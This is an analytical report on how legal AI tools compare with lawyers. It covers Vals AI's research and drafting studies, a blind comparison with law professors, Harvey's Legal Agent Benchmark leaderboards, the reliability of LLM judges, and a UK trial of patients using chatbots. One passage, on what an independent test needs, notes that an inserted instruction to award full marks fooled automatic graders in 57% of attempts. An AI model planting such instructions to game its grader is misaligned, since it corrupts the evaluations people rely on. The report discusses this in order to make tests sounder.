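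The lawyers did much worse on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator, has authority over non-profit bodies. They scored 18%, while every AI product scored 80% or more. The lawyers gave the general rule and one weak case but left out the exceptions. Brevity is a poor excuse for that omission, because a trade association that relied on their answer might wrongly conclude that the regulator had no authority over it.

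The lawyers scored lower on average but received fewer zeros. An accuracy score of zero meant that the answer was substantively wrong or missing. Some of the AI products' zeros came from technical faults, and sometimes a product responded that it could not find the right documents. Blanks and confident mistakes lower the average equally, although only the mistakes are likely to lead to serious errors for clients. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI gives fuller answers than that it makes fewer serious errors.

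One pair of figures in the report looks wrong. Vals AI says that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those numbers would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but their published lead is between 5 and 9 points, which is the safer figure to quote.

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key companies were missing from the study, and that at least one major company took part and then kept its results private. The questions were also unusually clear. Many specified which state's law to search, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Our tenant would not know to tell a chatbot the type of landlord or the date the court received the papers.

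### Drafting contracts

LegalBenchmarks.ai, a group that tests legal AI tools, published a contract-drafting study in September 2025. According to LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025), the group gave 30 drafting tasks supplied by practising lawyers to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. A draft counted as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate. The group used both automated scoring and expert reviewers to mark the drafts.

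The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools' drafts 57% on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 73.3%, ahead of the best lawyer at 70%, a difference of one reliable draft across 30 tasks (22 against 21). The study assessed 450 drafts, or 15 per task, and if each of the 13 tools drafted once per task, only about two of those 15 were by lawyers. With so few human drafts, even the gap between Gemini and the average lawyer could be luck. The results suggest that a typical tool matched a typical lawyer, but nobody can yet say whether the best tool was better than the best lawyer.

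When a clause carried a high legal risk, 83% of the specialist tools' drafts included an explicit warning, compared with 55% of the general tools' drafts and none of the lawyers'. In one case, the client wanted a penalty clause that might have been unenforceable in New York, and the lawyers drafted it without comment. A lawyer might raise such a point in a covering email or phone call, which the study would not have captured, but a client who never heard about the risk could lose money.

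The lawyers did better than the AI tools when they had to work out what the client wanted or combine several sources. One task supplied a template, a term sheet, some emails and a screenshot, and only the human draft correctly copied the companies' details from the screenshot. But in a simpler task, one lawyer typed a 10% penalty as 9%, a mistake none of the tools made. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the tools took a few seconds.

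Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) notes that some companies withdrew from this study too, or took part on condition of anonymity.

Two other comparisons are less favourable to AI, or less clear. *LexGenius* (2025) gave 12 models and human experts 11 legal tasks. The models were fairly good at understanding legal provisions, but fell short of the experts in legal reasoning, judicial practice and ethics. These experts may have been harder to beat than the average lawyers Vals AI recruited. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (2026) reports an April 2026 test of contract review in which Ivo, a specialist product, performed almost identically to an experienced attorney and well ahead of Anthropic's Claude for Word. If there was only one attorney, as the article suggests, the test is weak evidence about lawyers in general. Still, it weakly suggests that AI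 may have closed the gap in contract work that Vals AI found in early 2025.

### Law professors mark each other and the machines

The most careful comparison so far involves teaching. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), Salinas, Frieders and colleagues asked contracts professors to judge answers to students' questions without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them. The Stanford-led team invited all 60 American professors who had taught from a particular casebook in the previous four years. Sixteen took part, from 14 law schools. They were more likely than the full 60 to have tenure and to work at a top-ranked school, so they were probably not a weak group.

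Each professor submitted eight questions of the sort students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40 from the pool. Ten were about a case or a piece of legislation, ten about a legal doctrine, ten about the policy behind a rule, and ten about an invented situation. In one invented situation, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then, when the swimmers are halfway there, shouts that the offer is off.

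Each professor next answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers told them to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that could consult the casebook, each answered all 40 questions. The researchers told both to roughly match the length of the professors' sample answers, which was usually between 50 and 108 words.

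Finally, the professors saw pairs of answers side by side and picked the one they would rather give a student. They never judged their own work and could not declare a tie. They made 2,918 comparisons in total, some of them between the two models.

On average, the models won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. All 16 judges preferred the models overall, each choosing them in at least 56% of comparisons. The result barely changed with the type of question. Gemini won 77% of comparisons on questions about cases and legislation and 74% on questions about invented facts, where it could not simply recall an answer. The professors' results varied widely. One won only 3% of comparisons with the models, and the best won about half (51%).

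Judges could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm a student's learning. They flagged an average of 3.53% of the models' answers and 12.06% of the professors'. Again, the professors differed widely, from 1% for the best to almost 40% for the worst, so the best professor was flagged less often than the models were on average.

Salinas and colleagues tested whether the judges simply preferred the models' polished style. They tidied the formatting of all the answers, then measured seven features of the writing: length, structure, readability, confidence of tone, references to legal authority, hedged or nuanced reasoning, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They used these features alone to predict which answer each judge would choose. Longer answers tended to win, and answers that were easier to read tended to lose. But the models won more often than the predictions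 implied, even in the comparisons where their style helped them least. At least part of their advantage therefore seems to come from what the answers said, though it is hard to say how large that part is because measuring surface features cannot capture everything about style.

The three-minute limit is a bigger problem. It is realistic for a conversation after class, but a professor with an hour and a library, or a lawyer with a paying client, would have written a better answer. The study therefore compares models with experts' quick answers. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out the few answers where a professor did not teach the topic or had needed to look something up. This rules out unfamiliar topics as the explanation, but not time pressure.

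The study also involved no client. The question about the swimming race contains every fact the student needs, whereas our tenant's adviser must work out which facts matter and ask for them. First-year contract law has been written about extensively, and a harmful answer in this study is one that confuses a student, which is much less serious than one that makes someone lose her home. The professors' preferences also do not show whether students learned more.

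The professors judged the answers in August 2025, when both models were among the most advanced available. To assess newer models, Salinas and colleagues used an LLM judge, which ranked every model above the average professor and put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 first. The reliability of that ranking depends on how well an LLM can replace human markers.

### A test of whole assignments

All these tests use fairly short tasks. Harvey, the legal AI company, built its Legal Agent Benchmark to resemble the longer assignments a partner gives a junior lawyer. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. The model works as an agent, meaning it opens files, searches them and writes documents by itself over many steps.

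One task concerns the fictional sale of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which give the other party new rights if somebody buys the company. A major customer might be able to cancel, for example. The buyer needs to know this before signing, because the business could lose much of its value on the day of the sale.

The agent receives a short instruction from the partner and a folder with eight important contracts, along with papers that may be irrelevant, such as an annual report and a pay plan. It has to find the clauses, work out how much money is at stake, recommend what to do about each risk, and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

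Harvey planted nine legal issues in the documents, and the memo is marked pass or fail on each of 57 criteria. To pass one, the memo must point out that an exclusive licence would stop being exclusive after the sale. Others require the total financial exposure, a timetable for getting the other parties' consent, and an explanation of how the contracts' definitions of a change of control differ.

The memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria. Harvey reports the share of assignments that pass, called the all-pass rate. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report which finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because the two it misses could change the price of the deal. That reasoning holds for missed risks, but the criteria also cover matters such as severity ratings and formatting, so a memo can fail without containing a serious error. This standard is much stricter than the Legal Aid Agency's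 standard for solicitors' files, under which a firm can keep its contract if its advice is adequate but sometimes limited.

### From 7.1% to 20.8%

Scores on the benchmark have risen since May 2026, but they come from different versions of it. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first scores, on tasks that Harvey had kept private. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, then built its own version with 120 private tasks from Harvey. This version used different software to run the agents, left out Harvey's custom tools and relied on a single LLM judge (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026).

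The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* describes, has revised tasks and three LLM judges. It also checks for material hallucinations, which are invented or unsupported statements that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. A single one reduces the score for that assignment to zero. (Vals AI runs its own version as well, with two LLM judges.)

| When | Version | Leading model | All-pass rate |
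|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Harvey's private set | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, first version | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% |

Scores on the two versions of the test are not directly comparable, so the last column does not show that performance nearly tripled in six months. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.2% on the first version in July, while Claude Fable 5.2, a later release, scores only 7.2% on version 1.1. The newer model is probably not worse at law. Version 1.1 added a separate check for material hallucinations, and the model averages 0.75 of them per assignment.

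Comparisons within one version are more reliable, and they show progress. On version 1.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 8.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) scores 15.0%. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports a larger rise on Harvey's own version, from 4.6% to 14.6%.

Astra for Law is GPT-6.2 Astra with detailed instructions for legal work and a search index of more than 310 million web addresses. OpenAI says it earned full credit nearly 40% more often than ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis's test. On 120 assignments, that is about seven more passes, which could be luck. A score of 20.8% on a test of that size is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 29%. The gap is smaller on Harvey's version, where Astra for Law scored 16.2% and the ordinary model 14.6%. Our tenant cannot use Astra for Law, because OpenAI offers it only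 to business customers who request access.

### No lawyer has a published score

Neither of Harvey's two reports gives a score for a lawyer, Artificial Analysis lists only models, and nobody else seems to have published a lawyer's score. The 20.8% therefore doesn't show whether Astra for Law is better or worse than lawyers. When Harvey published its first results, Grupen and colleagues concluded that AI could not yet deliver complete legal work, but perhaps most lawyers can't either by the same standard.

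Lawyers might well score badly. In the first Vals study they got between 50% and 80% of the points on much shorter tasks, and anyone who misses even one point in twenty will rarely meet all 57 criteria for a memo. But a junior lawyer at a large firm would have days to work on the Crestview memo, could ask the partner what she wanted, and would have a colleague read the draft. A fair trial would give lawyers the same files and a realistic deadline, then have markers grade their memos and the models' without knowing which was which. It would be expensive, but it need not cover all 120 assignments.

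### Why 94.4% of the criteria becomes 20.8% of the assignments

Astra for Law meets 94.4% of the individual criteria on version 1.1, which is compatible with the 20.8% figure because each task has so many criteria. Harvey's public set has more than 75,000 criteria across 1,250 tasks, an average of over 60 per task.

If each criterion independently had a 94.4% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all 60 would be 0.944^60, or about 3% (with 62 criteria, it would still be about 3%). The observed rate is roughly seven times higher, so the failures must be concentrated in some assignments, while others have none.

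The Crestview task suggests why, since each planted issue has between four and nine criteria. An agent that never opens the relevant contract will fail most of that issue's criteria together, and one that finds every clause may pass nearly everything.

The calculation assumes that Artificial Analysis's private tasks have about as many criteria as the public ones. If they averaged only 27, independent failures alone would produce a rate near 20.8%. But 27 criteria is less than half the average for the public tasks, so clustering is the more likely explanation.

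At 60 criteria per assignment, Astra for Law misses about three on average. A fifth of its assignments have no misses, so the rest average about four. A supervising lawyer would have to check the whole memo because she wouldn't know where the faults were, though she would probably be pleased with four faults in 60 if she did. A fault could be a missing heading or a failure to mention the clause that lets the main customer end its contract. The test also has only five assignments in each area of law, too few to establish that the model is dependable on commercial leases, for example.

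A model can also meet most of the criteria and still invent material. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, the highest rate among the leading models, but it averages 1.68 material hallucinations per assignment and scores only 8.9%. Astra for Law averages 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment, or about one in every 33 assignments. This may be the most important difference between the two models for someone who cannot check the sources herself.

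### Better at what, and than whom?

AI tools have beaten the average lawyer working without AI at answering questions about documents, summarising them and analysing transcripts. They also beat lawyers without AI at American legal research overall, though not on every kind of question. They beat the average professor at writing short answers to contracts students' questions, when the professor had three minutes and no books. The models tested are now at least a year old, so current ones would probably win by more.

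The tests do not show that AI tools outperform lawyers at extracting information, building chronologies or drafting contracts, where the typical tool and the typical lawyer performed about equally well. Lawyers did better at redlining and researching company filings in early 2025, but those results are too old to describe current models. No test compared AI tools with lawyers on whole assignments or looked at a tenant's possession claim, and the Vals and Stanford studies covered only American law.

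AI has at best roughly tied with the top humans in these tests. The top professor matched the models, and the best drafting tool finished one task ahead of the best lawyer. None of the tests compared AI alone with a lawyer using the same AI, and none included people with no legal help. A tool that beats an average lawyer on a well-framed question would presumably also beat a tenant using a search engine. But a tenant using the tool would have to frame the question herself, and only trials with real users can show how much of the advantage would remain.

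## Who runs these tests, and can their grading be trusted?

Most of the tests that compare AI with lawyers come from companies that sell legal AI, develop the models or are paid to evaluate them. Language models also do much of the grading, because lawyers are slow and expensive. Both are reasons to treat the scores with caution. For example, two companies that run Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark give the same model scores of 23.3% and 13.1%.

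### Who sets, runs and marks the tests

Harvey sells AI to law firms, and it also wrote the tasks and marking criteria for the Legal Agent Benchmark, so it decides what the test counts as good legal work. There is little sign that the tasks favour OpenAI, although its start-up fund was an early investor in Harvey and its Astra for Law leads Artificial Analysis's version of the test. The 19 November leaderboard in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) has Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 27.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra twelfth with 16.3%.

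Sellers' claims about their own products deserve more suspicion. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, and its rival LexisNexis both sell AI research tools. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, cite an outside study of three such tools that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, despite claims that such products were "hallucination-free". The tools have probably improved since then, but the result is a good reason to have someone other than the seller test them.

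Model developers write tests too. OpenAI's HealthBench marks models' replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines mark legal writing, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which did the marking, agreed with doctors on 34 key criteria about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. That is reassuring, although OpenAI supplied both the test and the marker.

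Vals AI and Artificial Analysis don't sell legal AI, so they have less reason to favor a particular product. But they depend on Harvey for these tasks, and Artificial Analysis built its current version in collaboration with Harvey. Neither company discloses on its results page who pays for the runs.

University researchers usually have no product to promote, but they work with smaller samples, such as the 16 professors in the Stanford-led study.

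Public bodies can also test legal AI. Poland's Public Procurement Office, which supports the tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts, initiated the study by Karp and colleagues to learn whether language models could help the tribunal's members. Three models took the written parts of the tribunal's 2025 entry exam under the same time limits as human candidates, and the official exam committee marked their work. As a possible buyer, the office would have gained nothing from inflated scores.

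| Test | Who wrote the tasks | Who ran the models | Who marked the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's legal research study | Law firms | Vals AI | Lawyers and law librarians |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Vals AI's version | Harvey | Vals AI | Two LLM judges |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Artificial Analysis's version | Harvey | Artificial Analysis | Three LLM judges |
| Stanford-led study | Contracts professors | University researchers | Contracts professors |
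| Polish tribunal exam | The exam's organisers | Researchers working with the procurement office | The exam committee, then an LLM judge |

### How often expert markers agree

Suppose two solicitors each read the same 100 letters of advice, including our tenant's, and pass or fail every one. Each passes 80 letters, and they reach the same verdict on 84. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two people who each passed 80% of the letters at random would agree on about 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures agreement above the chance level, as a share of the maximum possible above that level. Here it is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

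If the solicitors gave marks on a scale, they could use a weighted kappa, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

The intraclass correlation is another measure for numerical marks. It is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the pieces of work, rather than from differences between markers and other noise.

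The best-known reliability figure for legal marking comes from a 1968 study that Nagl cites, in which 17 American law professors marked the same student essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation for a single professor was 0.58, so about two-fifths of the variation in one professor's marks came from something other than the essays. The average of all 17 professors' marks was far more reliable, at 0.96, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one marker, the reliability of the average of *n* markers is *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.58, the average of three markers would have a reliability of about 0.81.

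Newer research suggests that markers still disagree. Three reviewers who marked German case solutions without seeing each other's marks reached an agreement score of 0.63. In another German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 exam scripts on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap grows with the number of markers, so two markers would typically differ by less. But a student needs only four points to pass, so the choice of marker could easily decide the result.

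A detailed marking scheme helps markers agree. In a German mock exam that Nagl reviews, the spread between markers was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. But the scheme can be wrong. The council and Shelter gave different accounts of the deadline for our tenant's landlord. If a marking scheme were based on the council's page, every marker might agree with the others and wrongly fail a solicitor who followed the Act.

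Some disagreement is legitimate, since lawyers can reasonably reach different conclusions. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, properly argued answer as wrong. A marker using a checklist can follow that rule only if the checklist's author foresaw the alternative answer or the marker may depart from the list.

Checklists may also miss quality that lawyers recognise when they compare answers directly. JudgmentBench, another study in Nagl's review, had lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks. Researchers had deliberately produced the answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers' judgements had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored them against a checklist. This favours the Stanford-led team's method over Harvey's, but Nagl points out that the three levels were artificial and that nobody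 had validated the checklists. Comparing pairs also can't show whether either answer is good enough to give a client.

### Can a language model mark legal work?

The Polish exam produced the worst result for LLM graders. Each model had to write a judgment in a procurement dispute, marked out of 100, and a pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. Karp and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the same three judgments.

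| Model that wrote the judgment | Exam committee | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o and the committee mostly agreed about style but disagreed about the law. The committee gave all three judgments zero for their use of legal provisions, partly because the models had misapplied real articles and cited ones that did not exist, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 out of 30. GPT-4o also scored Bielik's judgment, which was dated before the appeal it decided, only five points below the best. The judgments looked sound at first glance and briefly misled the committee too.

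Three judgments are a tiny sample, and GPT-4o marked no human candidates' work, so nobody knows whether it would have been as generous to them. The committee presumably knew it was marking AI work, because the real candidates had already finished. It may also have been somewhat inconsistent. Karp and colleagues report that it criticised Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. The two criticisms can't both be right, though the mistake may be in the report. These problems don't come close to explaining the 77-point gap for Bielik.

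A better explanation is that GPT-4o was a poor choice of judge. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) tested it and 26 other models as markers of German law exams. The models marked 16 students' answers to a public-law case and 71 answers to a criminal-law case, and the paper used quadratic weighted kappa to measure how closely each model's marks matched the human ones.

| Model, with the marking scheme and a sample solution | Public law | Criminal law |
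|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

In public law, GPT-5 and human assistants agreed equally well with the course instructor when given the same marking scheme (both 0.91). Without the scheme or the solution, GPT-5's agreement fell to 0.58. The scheme helped more than the solution, which suggests that a capable model mainly needs a description of what the examiner values.

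The 0.91 rests on only 16 answers to one question about a ban on feeding pigeons. It is also the best result from 108 combinations of model and instructions, so luck probably raised it a little. In criminal law, the answers were more than four times as long, and a legal expert, not the instructor, wrote the marking scheme afterwards. No figure exists for how closely the human markers agreed on those answers, so we cannot tell whether 0.60 means that GPT-5 marked badly or that the marks it had to match were unreliable.

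GPT-5.1 was much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5, at grading the same material. An evaluator who validates one model as a judge and then switches to its successor may end up with a bad judge without knowing it.

The Stanford-led study offers better evidence for a narrower task. Salinas and colleagues tested whether Meta's Llama-4 Maverick could predict which of two short answers most professors would prefer. To compare it fairly with a professor, they left out each professor in turn and used the majority view of the others as the benchmark. Maverick matched the majority about as reliably as the professor who agreed most with the others. LLM judges are known to favour models from their own family, but Maverick could not do so here because none of the models it went on to rank came from Meta.

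But the professors agreed with each other on only about 65% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the type of question, when random choices would agree 50% of the time. The validation also used answers of around 100 words. Choosing the better of two paragraphs is much easier than noticing that a long memo has left out a clause, which is what the judges in Harvey's benchmark must do. Salinas and colleagues are cautious about the exact order of closely ranked models.

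LLM judges also seem to do well with simple yes-or-no criteria. In Legal Research Bench, a 2026 test that Nagl reviews, LLM judges from three developers agreed with the majority of three lawyers at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, whereas individual lawyers agreed with each other at 0.64. The comparison slightly favours the models, because a majority's judgments are more consistent than one person's. Models are less dependable when the law is open to argument. In a study of Thai bar exams, when examiners had split, 22 of 26 LLM judges gave marks at or near the majority view, and none reproduced the defensible minority view.

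Human graders make plain mistakes as well. When researchers examined the largest differences between a model's marks and professors' marks on American law exams, they found errors in both.

Even a very accurate judge can distort an all-pass rate. Suppose a memo meets all 60 of its criteria, and the judge wrongly fails one criterion in 100. If those mistakes are independent, the memo has only a 55% chance of passing (0.99^60). We therefore need to know how often the judges in Harvey's benchmark agree with lawyers, but Nagl lists that benchmark among the tests with no published figure for this.

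### One benchmark, two leaderboards

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both use 120 private tasks from Harvey, probably the same ones, but they rank the models differently. Vals AI warns readers not to compare its scores with Artificial Analysis's. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scores 23.3% on Vals AI's leaderboard, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but 13.1% on Artificial Analysis's, behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon, Vals AI's leader, is not in Artificial Analysis's top 15 entries, but nine models have scores from both companies.

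The most obvious difference is that Artificial Analysis gives an assignment zero if it contains a material hallucination, and Vals AI does not. Muse Wonder Full averages 0.62 material hallucinations per assignment. If these were spread randomly across assignments, about 54% of assignments would contain none (e^−0.62). Giving the rest a zero would reduce Vals AI's 23.3% to about 12.6%, close to Artificial Analysis's 13.1%. The table repeats this calculation for all nine models, using Artificial Analysis's highest-scoring entry for each.

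| Model | Vals AI | Material hallucinations per assignment | Vals AI's score with the zero rule (estimate) | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 0.89 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 0.62 | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 0.36 | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 0.74 | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 0.06 | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 0.05 | 11.5% | 11.1% |
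| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 0.09 | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 0.75 | 2.4% | 7.2% |

For seven of the nine models, the estimate is within two points of Artificial Analysis's score. The four OpenAI models invent very little and score about the same on both leaderboards, while the Muse models and Grok invent much more and lose around half their score or more. The zero rule is therefore probably the main reason the rankings differ.

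The calculation is rough because hallucinations may not be spread randomly across assignments. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucinations, for instance, may have occurred mostly in assignments it would have failed anyway. Artificial Analysis could settle the question by publishing each model's pass rate before and after applying the rule.

The judges also differ. Vals AI averages the verdicts of GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis uses three newer models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) and reports that they showed minimal favouritism towards their own work. The OpenAI models did not score noticeably lower with Artificial Analysis, which suggests that its judges are not much stricter overall. However, something else could have raised those scores and hidden a difference in strictness.

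That something could be the harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools and controls when it continues. Vals AI changed Harvey's harness in several ways. For example, the software now condenses earlier material when a model runs out of room for text, instead of ending the attempt, and it prompts a model to continue if it stops without signalling that it has finished. Artificial Analysis built its version of the test on different software. Some such difference seems to have hurt Qwen 4 Max, which met 95.7% of the criteria on Vals AI's version but only 91.2% on Artificial Analysis's. Hallucinations alone would not explain that drop. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions (94.6% and 93.8%).

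Gemini 4 Argon leads Muse Wonder Full on Vals AI's leaderboard by four or five assignments out of 120. A gap that small could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is the better model.

A law firm choosing between these models should probably give more weight to Artificial Analysis's ranking, because an invented statement in a memo can cost a client money. Vals AI's scores are more useful to someone who has a lawyer to check every statement against the documents and wants to know whether a model finds everything it should.

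Vals AI also reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no model could have met them, and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Under all-pass marking, an assignment with even one impossible criterion cannot be passed. If the 17 criteria were in 17 different assignments, 14% of the assignments were impossible to pass. That would have lowered a score of 14% by only about two points, but even a perfect lawyer could not have scored above 86%.

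Vals AI also found that the marking software did not preserve tracked changes in Word documents, so the judges could not see what a model had inserted or deleted when it edited a contract. Vals AI fixed the bug and sent the correction to Harvey.

### What an independent test needs

An independent evaluator needs secret tasks, because developers can train their models on public ones. Secrecy is hard to maintain, since testing a model normally means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. The tasks also have to be up to date, because the 2025 answer to a question about section 21 notices would now be wrong. But secrecy makes errors harder to find, and outsiders could not have spotted Harvey's 17 impossible criteria if its tasks had been secret. An evaluator could reduce this problem by having lawyers with no stake in the result attempt the tasks first, and by publishing old tasks once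 it has replaced them.

The markers should not know whether a lawyer or a model wrote the work, and each should mark it before seeing anyone else's grade. Lawyers cannot read everything, so an LLM judge could mark every assignment while lawyers mark a random sample. Nagl recommends first testing the judge on work for which the right result is known. For example, an empty memo or a copy of the client's papers should score close to zero, and an invented case should not earn extra marks. Adding an instruction to award full marks should not raise the memo's score either, but this trick worked in 57% of attempts in one study of automatic graders. The evaluator must repeat these checks whenever the judge changes.

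The evaluator also needs lawyers' scores on the same assignments, which are still missing for Harvey's benchmark.

The evaluator should then publish how often the lawyers agreed with each other, how often the LLM judge agreed with them, and each judge's scores. An average can hide disagreement between judges. If one of Vals AI's judges passed 30% of a model's assignments and the other passed 16%, the leaderboard would show 23%.

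Finally, readers need to know who paid for the tasks, the runs and the markers, whether any of those funders invests in a company under test, and whether companies could withdraw their results. Nagl's review, for example, names the German foundation that funded the work and discloses that Nagl works on LLM judges himself and that five of the studies he cites are his own.

Running the models is fairly cheap. Vals AI reported a cost of $25.46 per assignment for GPT-6 Astra, or about $3,000 for all 120 assignments. Lawyers' time would cost far more, but the Legal Aid Agency already pays for it in its file reviews.

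## What happens when clients, patients and professionals use the advice?

A test score shows how well a model does when somebody gives it all the relevant facts and marks its answer as written. Real users leave facts out, misread the reply or ignore it. In a large British experiment, members of the public did far worse with three chatbots than the chatbots did alone, and no better than people who mostly used search engines and health websites. Professionals seem to benefit more from AI. It improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans in Kenya and helped law students check debt claims in a study based on Los Angeles cases, though neither study showed that patients or debtors were better off as a result. Human reviewers catch many of a model's mistakes, but they also accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

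### Patients with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were ill. Each participant read a description of symptoms, such as a persistent headache, and details of the person's life and medical history. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

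The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or the NHS website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
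| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, so the models lost roughly 26 percentage points of their advantage because they never got the full story or misunderstood it. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information that a doctor would have asked for. Only seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later.

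At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions participants then put in their answers, 38.7% were right, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions from the bad. Small changes in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

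Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition when the people using them scored below 20% on scenarios involving it. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios from real people. Simulating clients to save money might mislead evaluators of legal AI in the same way.

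The experiment took place in 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots on sale now. A newer model that asks better questions could recover much of the first loss. The participants also received £2.25 for responding to an imaginary illness, and someone who was really ill might try harder. But only another trial with real people could show that the gap had closed. A higher exam score would not be enough.

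Users with some training may do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Medical students probably know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, whereas most patients lack that knowledge and most tenants with an eviction notice lack the legal equivalent.

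### Litigants without lawyers

There seems to be no comparable trial in law. According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), there is no empirical evidence on the quality of the legal advice chatbots give users. Developers appear more willing to let chatbots give such advice. Anthropic's 2023 principles for Claude favoured replies that avoided giving the impression of specific legal advice and suggested consulting a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares Claude to a brilliant friend who has a lawyer's knowledge. Lawyers answer for their advice, but *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) points out that a layperson who relies on a chatbot has to make the decision and bear the risk without the training to judge the advice.

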